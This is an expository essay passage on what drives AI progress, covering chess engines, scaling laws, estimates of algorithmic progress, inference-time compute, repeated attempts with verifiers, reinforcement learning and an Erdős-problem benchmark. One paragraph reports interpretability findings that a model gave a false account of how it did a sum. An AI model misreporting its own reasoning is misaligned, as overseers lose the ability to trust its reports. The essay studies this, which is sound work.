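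Stockfish and Leela are still improving through changes to their programs. Stockfish gained about 46 points between versions 16 and 17, over 14 months of testing small changes. Leela gained more than 100 points when its developers replaced its older network with a Chessformer of about the same size, and it has since beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Braun's program gained 137 points from its last tenfold increase in search, so at this level one good change to the network can add nearly as much strength as a machine several times faster.

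### What games leave out

The rules of chess are fixed and fully built into the program, so it can calculate the exact position that each of a million moves would lead to without playing any of them. A scientist can't work out a new drug's effects this way and has to wait for experiments, so faster thinking helps more in chess than in drug research.

AlphaZero could learn from millions of its own games because the rules of chess and Go determine whether each one was won, lost or drawn. Few problems outside games and mathematics come with such an automatic and error-free check. Without one, a program that practises alone may reinforce its own mistakes.

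Chess strength is also a single narrow skill. AlphaZero's method works for Go as well, but it needs a separately trained network for each game. People invented alpha-beta pruning, Monte Carlo tree search and the design of Chessformer, although computers tested the changes and trained the networks. Chess engines can only choose moves, so none has found a better way to build chess engines.

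## Have language models improved through more computation or better design?

The people who build a language model directly specify very little of what it does. They choose an architecture, which determines how signals pass through the network, and an objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Training sets the parameters, which determine the rest.

Almost every large language model uses some version of the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model first compares each position in the text with the earlier positions and takes in information from those that match best, a step called attention. In "Anna was late because she missed the bus", for example, attention can add information from "Anna" to the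 list for "she". A small network then processes each position separately.

The designers decide how many layers there are, but not what counts as a match. They don't program in the connection between pronouns and people. Training shifts the parameters towards that connection because it improves the predictions. In this sense training uses computation to produce organisation, and a better recipe produces more organisation from the same computation.

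### What ten times the computation buys

Researchers track training by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −log p. A confident correct prediction has a loss near 0, and a probability of one in eight gives about 2.1. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had fitted to the average loss in 2022:

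L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes.

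Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. If the exponents a and b are both 0.1, the best use of ten times the compute is about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. That divides both error terms by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, so the reducible error (everything except E) falls by about 11 per cent. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times the compute.

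An exponent of 0.05 is on the low side. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 for small transformers, and Hoffmann's team had earlier found 0.154. At those values, halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 and 90 times as much compute, respectively. These are still large increases, though a small fall in average loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

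In 1998 Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 who had to explain why superhuman machines never arrived. Vinge thought the most likely explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that software's effectiveness rises at best with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add at most a fixed amount to the effectiveness of software. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

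Something like his law does hold on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty, so that a model scores about 50 per cent when the two are equal. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Among models that share a recipe, capability rose by about 0.39 for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, closing the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 with computation alone would take around 500 times as much compute. That rate comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the families taken separately give estimates from 200 to 6,000 times.

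The capability score also predicts the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people need for them. Combined with the relationship between compute and the score, this means that ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks about four times as long, so the gains are not logarithmic on this scale. Whether Murphy's Counterpoint describes language models therefore depends on how effectiveness is measured, which Vinge did not specify.

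Vinge also suggested watching how people build large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they continued to use deterministic software engineering, but he expected superhuman intelligence if they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology. Training a neural network is much closer to the biology-like methods.

### Dividing the credit

Chess programmers could run an old engine on a new machine. The equivalent for language models would be to train one with the methods of 2012 and the computing budget of 2023, which would be very expensive and produce a poor model, so researchers mostly work from records of past models.

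In the 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that were tested on the same few text-prediction benchmarks. They added the calendar year to the scaling formula, treating each year's better methods as if they multiplied the model's parameters and training text. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over 2014 to 2023, that would reduce the compute needed 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Counted in doublings, computation supplied a little under two-thirds of the progress. A second method, which averages what each factor contributes to the fall in prediction error, put computation's share at 60 to 95 per cent.

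No model in the data directly shows a saving of 22,000 times. Better methods and larger budgets also arrived together, so the statistics can't cleanly separate their effects. The paper assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is false, as one of its authors concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Parker Whitfill, a critic, calculated that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower.

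Ho and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem by first measuring the effect of compute within a single model family, where the methods stay the same. They then attribute the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. By this estimate, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, but the three Llama families give a range from 1 to 50. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 capability units a year, of which better methods alone would have given about 0.3 units. On these central figures, better methods and more compute each account for roughly half of the improvement.

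*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several levels on an index of test scores, the paper fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the typical line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which a commenter on the full post reasonably took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The paper gives 20-fold as an overall guess for the coming year, with a range from 2 to 200.

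MIRI was measuring how quickly others catch up once someone reaches a level of capability. Latecomers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance using 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Catch-up estimates can therefore be right about how much compute a rival needs to copy an ability, but be of little use for measuring what better methods contribute to advances at the frontier.

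The estimated contribution of better methods also depends on the performance level that researchers choose as a target. In image recognition, an earlier study had found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match a famous network from 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made better methods look less important, because old designs soon reach it with extra computation. With a hard enough target, almost all the improvement would be attributed to better methods, because an old design might need an almost unlimited amount of computation to reach it. Vinge's dog is a more extreme case, since he doubted that running a dog's mind faster would ever produce human insight.

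### Designs that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings together, including the move to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes at once improved only 7.9-fold. Some of the savings evidently overlapped. Even after adding estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested, the researchers could account for an improvement of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

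Two changes improved efficiency more as the amount of compute grew. The larger was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, the leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

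A design with a larger compute exponent saves more compute as the budget grows, even if the design itself doesn't change. Suppose an old design has an exponent of 0.05 and a new one has 0.06, and they do equally well on some small compute budget. On 100,000 times that budget, the new design halves its reducible error. The old one would need a million times the budget to do the same, so the new design saves a factor of ten. On ten billion times the budget, it saves a factor of a hundred.

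The other change was a new rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. With a hundred times the compute, their rule gives about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the text. Hoffmann's team found in 2022 that parameters and text should grow equally, so each should be ten times larger. The old rule kept shrinking A/N^a but barely reduced B/D^b. The two rules roughly agree for small models but differ more as models get larger.

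Gundlach and colleagues extend their lines to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimate that better methods have cut the computation needed by a factor of 3,360 since 2012. The transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the new rule a factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Someone training a small model, with 10^16 operations, would have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law alone would have brought over the same period.

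The rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. One example is a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of plain transformers.

Economists usually write capability as the quality of the methods multiplied by training compute, so more of one can make up for less of the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better methods add nothing until developers have enough compute to exploit them.

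The experiments behind the growing savings were small, using models of at most 29 million parameters and compute budgets at least 10,000 times below those of 2023. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discusses, put the total above 20,000 for a budget about eight times larger, so the answer is sensitive to small changes in the fitted lines. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs. Larger tests will probably confirm the direction of the result but may change the exact figures.

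### Better text

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, but their designs are not very different. An Epoch AI author guesses that methods improved tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. The author thinks efficiency gains that grow with scale partly explain how such similar designs could differ so much, and that better training text explains much of the rest.

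Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the second explanation. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each stage from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. With a budget of 10^19 operations, switching from the oldest text to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. The oldest collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A program had selected the pages in the newest collection by searching a much larger part of the web for those likely to improve a model.

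The score came from ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice, and training on text chosen to be educational helps with such questions. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that an old model such as Llama 2 probably still beats the newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. Qwen3 was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code instead. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from choosing better training data.

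Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Many design changes keep training stable or fit a larger model into memory, so they mainly help by letting developers use more computation. Tests on small models largely miss this benefit. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre pages too.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Compute saved per year |
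|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Text prediction, from past models | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Many tests, frontier models | 6 times (1–50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Later models catching up | 16–60 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extended to large budgets | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small experiments with recipes and text | 1.6 times |

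Estimates of algorithmic progress can be misleading even when they agree closely, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all estimate a threefold or fourfold improvement each year, but one of them based its estimate on the falling price of using finished models, not on the compute needed to train them.

Better training text is hard to classify as an improvement in either computation or design. It doesn't make machines faster, and the people who select web pages aren't designing the model. But the text does change how the model becomes organised during training, much as schooling changes what a child's brain can do.

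### A smaller budget and a better memory

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's main model took about 100 times more training compute than the one before. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, and still did better on useful tasks such as coding. OpenAI has not published the amounts, so the compute comparison is an outside estimate.

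The saving came from post-training, which follows a model's initial training to predict text. From late 2024, developers used it to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a model match earlier performance with about a tenth of the initial training. In its example, a developer who used to spend $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on initial training and the same $2 million on post-training.

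This is the clearest recent case of better training methods achieving more than extra computation, but it leaves out two other uses of computation. A model that reasons at length uses more inference compute on every answer. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research also rose, from a projected $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of that paid for experiments. The final training run was smaller partly because the company had used so much computation to work out how to do it. Epoch AI expected the next main model to need more training compute again, since post-training was growing too fast to stay small for long.

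GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show the effect of organisation on a single finished model. The test consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for Astra, with the same parameters but different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that sets its tools and what it remembers between requests.

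ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning, so the model doesn't have to redo it, and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. The lower score cost $26,000 to produce and the higher one $19,000, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the difference.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been losing its reasoning and the oldest part of its history. OpenAI trains its models to work with memory of both, so the standard harness may lower their scores more than those of a model trained without such memory.

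ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43 per cent. Even if good memory tripled that score, it would still be below 1.5 per cent. Most of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Astra must therefore come from training, though we can't tell from the scores how much is due to a larger training budget and how much to better training methods.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually do much better than methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had tried to build in what people know, which was satisfying and helped at first. He singled out search and learning as the two general methods that can keep using more computation.

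In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton objected to designs that contain people's own discoveries, not to design in general, though people often quote the essay as saying that computation beats design. He wanted designs that let a machine make discoveries itself. The transformer fits his advice well, because it assumes less about language than an LSTM does and leaves more to be learned in training. It is still a design, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 budgets, doing without it would have taken hundreds of times as much compute.

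The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the networks that had transformed computer vision had a human insight built into them, namely that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. People had also designed the architectures and assembled the training data. He thought human ingenuity had moved to another part of the work without becoming less important. Later evidence on training text favours Brooks on this point, although programs now do much of the selecting.

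A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* defends Sutton with a different argument. Studies that split progress between methods and computation don't show what caused the better methods. The commenter argues that most of them would never have appeared if computation had stayed as expensive as it used to be, because researchers find them by trial and error and afterwards describe the process as more orderly than it was. Nobody can test this by rerunning history, but it fits the finding that the most valuable changes look modest in small experiments, since a researcher with a small computer would have had little reason to prefer them.

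The gains from computation also depend on design. A million-fold increase in computation would have improved language models far less without a design that could make use of it. When hardware improves but the methods for using it don't, the result is Chislenko's very fast insects.

### What training finds

If training produces a model's organisation, researchers should be able to find and describe that organisation in the finished model. They have done this fully only for very small models. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 100 plus 50 makes 37. The model first memorised the examples, then began to get new sums right after much more training. Nanda and colleagues found that it was turning each number into an angle and adding the numbers by rotation, although nobody had designed it to use trigonometry.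 The extra training had given the model a new method, rather than just making the old one faster or more accurate.

Large models are much harder to interpret. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal signals represented the approximate size of the answer, another represented its last digit, 5, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the school method of carrying the one. That explanation was wrong, so researchers can't learn how a model is organised simply by asking it.

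Lindsey and colleagues said that their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what was happening. Researchers can use such techniques to identify particular mechanisms, but they can't yet compare how well organised two models are, or explain why a larger model solves a problem that a smaller one can't.

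## Can a weaker model catch up by thinking longer or trying more often?

A trained model can use extra inference compute in two ways. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on the earlier ones, or it can attempt a question many times independently and select an answer by using a verifier or taking a vote.

A model that writes out its working can calculate 47 × 86 by finding that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then adding them to get 4,042. The addition depends on both earlier results. If the model instead answers 100 times without any working, it just has 100 guesses, because no attempt can use the results of another. But those attempts can all run at once on separate machines, whereas each step in a chain has to wait for the results it depends on. Adding machines therefore helps mainly with repeated attempts, and speeding up a chain requires a faster machine.

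### One longer chain

A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it writes something down. What it writes becomes part of its input, so it can take further steps by writing more. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested how much this helps. They trained a model on 1,000 worked solutions, and when it was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Sometimes it then found a mistake in its own work. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 50 to 57 per cent, which is only two more right answers out of 30. Making the model continue repeatedly soon stopped helping.

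Long chains of reasoning helped much more when a model had been trained to use them. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, while o1 solved 74 per cent. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more common.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks that people do worse when they have to think in words. In one, a model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and must judge whether new strings follow them too. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 36 percentage points below GPT-4o, which answered straight away. But on some of the other tasks, reasoning didn't hurt the models even though it hurts people.

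In July 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues published tasks on which several leading models got worse as they reasoned for longer. In a typical example, you have an apple and an orange, there is a 61 per cent probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and you must say how many fruits you have. The answer is two. The longer Anthropic's Claude models reasoned, the more such irrelevant details distracted them. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but were more easily misled by questions that resembled a familiar problem. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the weakness, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Developers have since released newer models, to which the results may not apply.

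### Many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. If p is 1 per cent, 300 tries succeed about 95 per cent of the time. For small p, it takes about 3/p tries to reach 95 per cent.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 300 tries | 10,000 tries |
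|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a range of mathematics and programming problems. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in public software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt.

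Within a family of models, the coverage curves had much the same shape, but the weaker models' curves were shifted towards more attempts. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger one's attempts to solve any given share of the problems.

Putting a model's average score into the formula overestimates the gain from repeated attempts when some problems are much harder for the model than others. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competition programming problems per attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 86 per cent of them in 10,000 attempts. It actually solved 7.1 per cent, because it had some chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest.

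All eight models in another family, Pythia, solved none of the problems in the same set in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspected that these models had seen too little code in training. If a model fails a problem 10,000 times, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 3 in 10,000, but we can't tell whether that chance is tiny or zero.

### Finding the right answer in the pile

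Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but someone still has to pick out the right answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the one that another model scored highest, and combining the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5 to only 41.4 per cent. Choosing the most common answer fails when the right one turns up once in a thousand attempts and some wrong answer turns up more often.

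A verifier doesn't need the right answer to be common, but it can make mistakes. Suppose a model is right 1 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass, but 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones also pass. Only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or about 17 per cent, are right. If f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

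p / (p + f(1 − p))

More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass the verifier, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Only 17 per cent of the weak model's accepted answers are right, so a stronger model that is right 20 per cent of the time would do better with a single unchecked attempt. For the weak model's share to reach 95 per cent, the verifier could accept only about one in every 1,900 wrong answers. A second, independent check as good as the first would raise the share from 17 to 80 per cent, but two tests of a program often miss the same mistake.

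In 2024, Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found this ceiling in practice. They let models retry programming exercises until a program passed the standard tests, then checked that program with a more thorough set. The weaker a model was at a single attempt, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. A weak model could therefore never match the single-attempt accuracy of a strong enough one, even with unlimited tries. If wrong programs did harm, the best number of attempts could be very small.

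Verifiers can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues took 122 competition problems and ran each problem's tests on solutions listed as correct. For 35 of the problems, some of those solutions failed. Their 56 per cent on SWE-bench Lite also depends on tests written for the eventual repair, which a programmer facing a new fault wouldn't have, so it is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

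Mathematics has a much better verifier in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. But Lean can't check whether the code matches what someone has written in English. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution.

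### A small model with more tries or a larger one with fewer

Many attempts with a small model can use as much computation as a few with a large one. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-70B, which has about nine times as many parameters, at equal inference compute. On three sets of mathematics problems, the small model solved a larger share in at least one attempt, but the large one almost always did better on competition programming. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per software fault with DeepSeek's weaker model fixed 29.6 per cent of the faults for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o fixed 24 per cent for $39.

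Also in 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues studied how the trade-off changes with difficulty. They sorted MATH problems by how often a small model solved them, then gave it more inference compute, either for fresh attempts or for revising its earlier answers. On problems it already solved reasonably often, it could beat a model about 14 times as large at equal total computation. On the hardest problems, the extra inference compute hardly helped, and training a larger model was a better use of the computation.

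Revising worked best on easier problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and new attempts. Revising also turned about 38 per cent of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote was needed to select among the versions. As in Hex, longer training looks better if the model will answer many questions.

Extra computation can make up for a weaker model's lower ability only if the model already has a realistic chance of solving the problem and a reliable verifier accepts correct answers and few wrong ones. Even then, using a stronger model may be cheaper.

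### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning might make a model give good answers more often without enabling it to solve anything new. If so, you could get the same answers from the base model, which has not had this training, by asking it enough times.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Distillation, however, could give a model new lines of reasoning from its teacher.

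Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts but no longer uses the approach that sometimes worked on B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

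The comparison is less reliable when answers are short. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. By this measure, the trained models kept their lead on AIME problems even with many attempts. But lucky guesses are a poor explanation for the programming results, since a random program will hardly ever pass a set of tests.

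Another reply was that the training had been too short and too narrow. In the ProRL project at NVIDIA, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the base model had failed at every attempt. It gained most where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, the trained model did no better or even did worse than the base model when each had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found.

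Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) controlled more carefully for what the model already knew. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. Afterwards the model could also handle longer combinations than any in its training. It had learned a general way of combining skills it already had, which is a change in organisation.

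*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can exceed the abilities of their base model if the training problems are arranged in a curriculum. This might work by making successes on hard problems frequent enough to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in a million tries will almost certainly fail all of 16 attempts, which leaves no success to reinforce. Practice on easier problems may raise its chance on the hard one to 1 in 20, and 16 attempts will then include a success more often than not.

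Part of this dispute is about how many attempts to count. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every proof, much as Levin search tries every program. Training adds nothing in that sense, but if it raises the chance of a proof from one in a billion to one in two, a proof that was out of practical reach now takes a couple of tries. Yue and colleagues showed that some apparent gains in ability are only better odds on problems the model could already solve within a few hundred tries. The later experiments are good evidence that training can do more than that, at least for small models on suitable problems.

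### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which are now a popular test for AI. In January 2026, attempts with AI succeeded only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, mostly on the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom then tested newer models on 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, had chosen these conjectures as especially interesting and difficult, and all were still unsolved as of August 2026.

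Five models got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access, and a solution counted only if Lean's checker accepted a proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, although the same money bought about twice as much text from Sol as from Astra.

The researchers had underestimated Astra's prices, so its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. They corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less, which excluded one that cost $405. However, the remaining budget shown to Astra as it worked was wrong, and it might have paced itself differently with the correct figure.

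Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures.

| Erdős's problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
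| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, including about $20,000 for the main test. The $405 solution to problem 1 came from the main test, so roughly $200,000 of extra attempts solved only two more conjectures.

Astra may still be able to settle the other conjectures. It tried most of them between two and five times, and a model with a one-in-three chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row 30 per cent of the time. If its chance on a conjecture is 1 per cent per attempt, it would need about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success, which would cost $90,000 at $300 each. Repeated attempts can also produce different arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct ones.

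Two successes against none is very little evidence about the models' overall ability. The repeated attempts make the difference on problems 74 and 126 clearer, because Astra solved them in all ten attempts, while the other four models failed all eight of theirs. If those models had an even chance on each attempt, the probability of eight failures would be 1 in 256. But if their chance was one in ten, eight failures would not be surprising, and about 30 attempts, costing $9,000, would probably be enough to solve one of the problems. Epoch AI made the extra attempts only with Astra, so its results don't show whether the weaker models could catch up.

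Lean removes almost all the verifier error, but it makes the task harder. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a known theorem that Lean's library lacked. Some of the models may have found a good argument but reached their spending limit while translating it into Lean.

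Outside such controlled tests, it is hard to tell how much of a result is due to the new model. When OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried or what the failures had cost. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a commentator who said that Sol and Fable had since proved one of the ten results in ordinary chats. So at least some of the results may not have needed Astra, although people who repeat a known success don't have to spend money on problems that no model can yet solve.

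In October 2026, OpenAI released results from a newer, unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by people or machines, including the five Astra solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release.

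According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Epoch AI had let Astra work for up to 72 hours on each conjecture. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a better model achieved more with modest inference compute than Astra did with many attempts.

The comparison isn't a fair test, though. OpenAI's average covers only the results it published, not the failures. Only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean proofs, and *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the company withdrew three manuscripts that had none. The same post quotes a user who said that his agents, running public models, had already solved some of the problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told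 Scientific American that people should treat claims of single-attempt solutions as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

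## When do many minds outperform one?

Minds that work at the same time can make separate attempts at the same problem, divide it, pool their opinions or check each other's work. Dividing a problem saves time only if the parts can be solved in parallel.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about machines in 1967, and Amdahl's law expresses it as a formula. Suppose a share s of a task has to happen in sequence, and n workers split the rest equally. They finish the task

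1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

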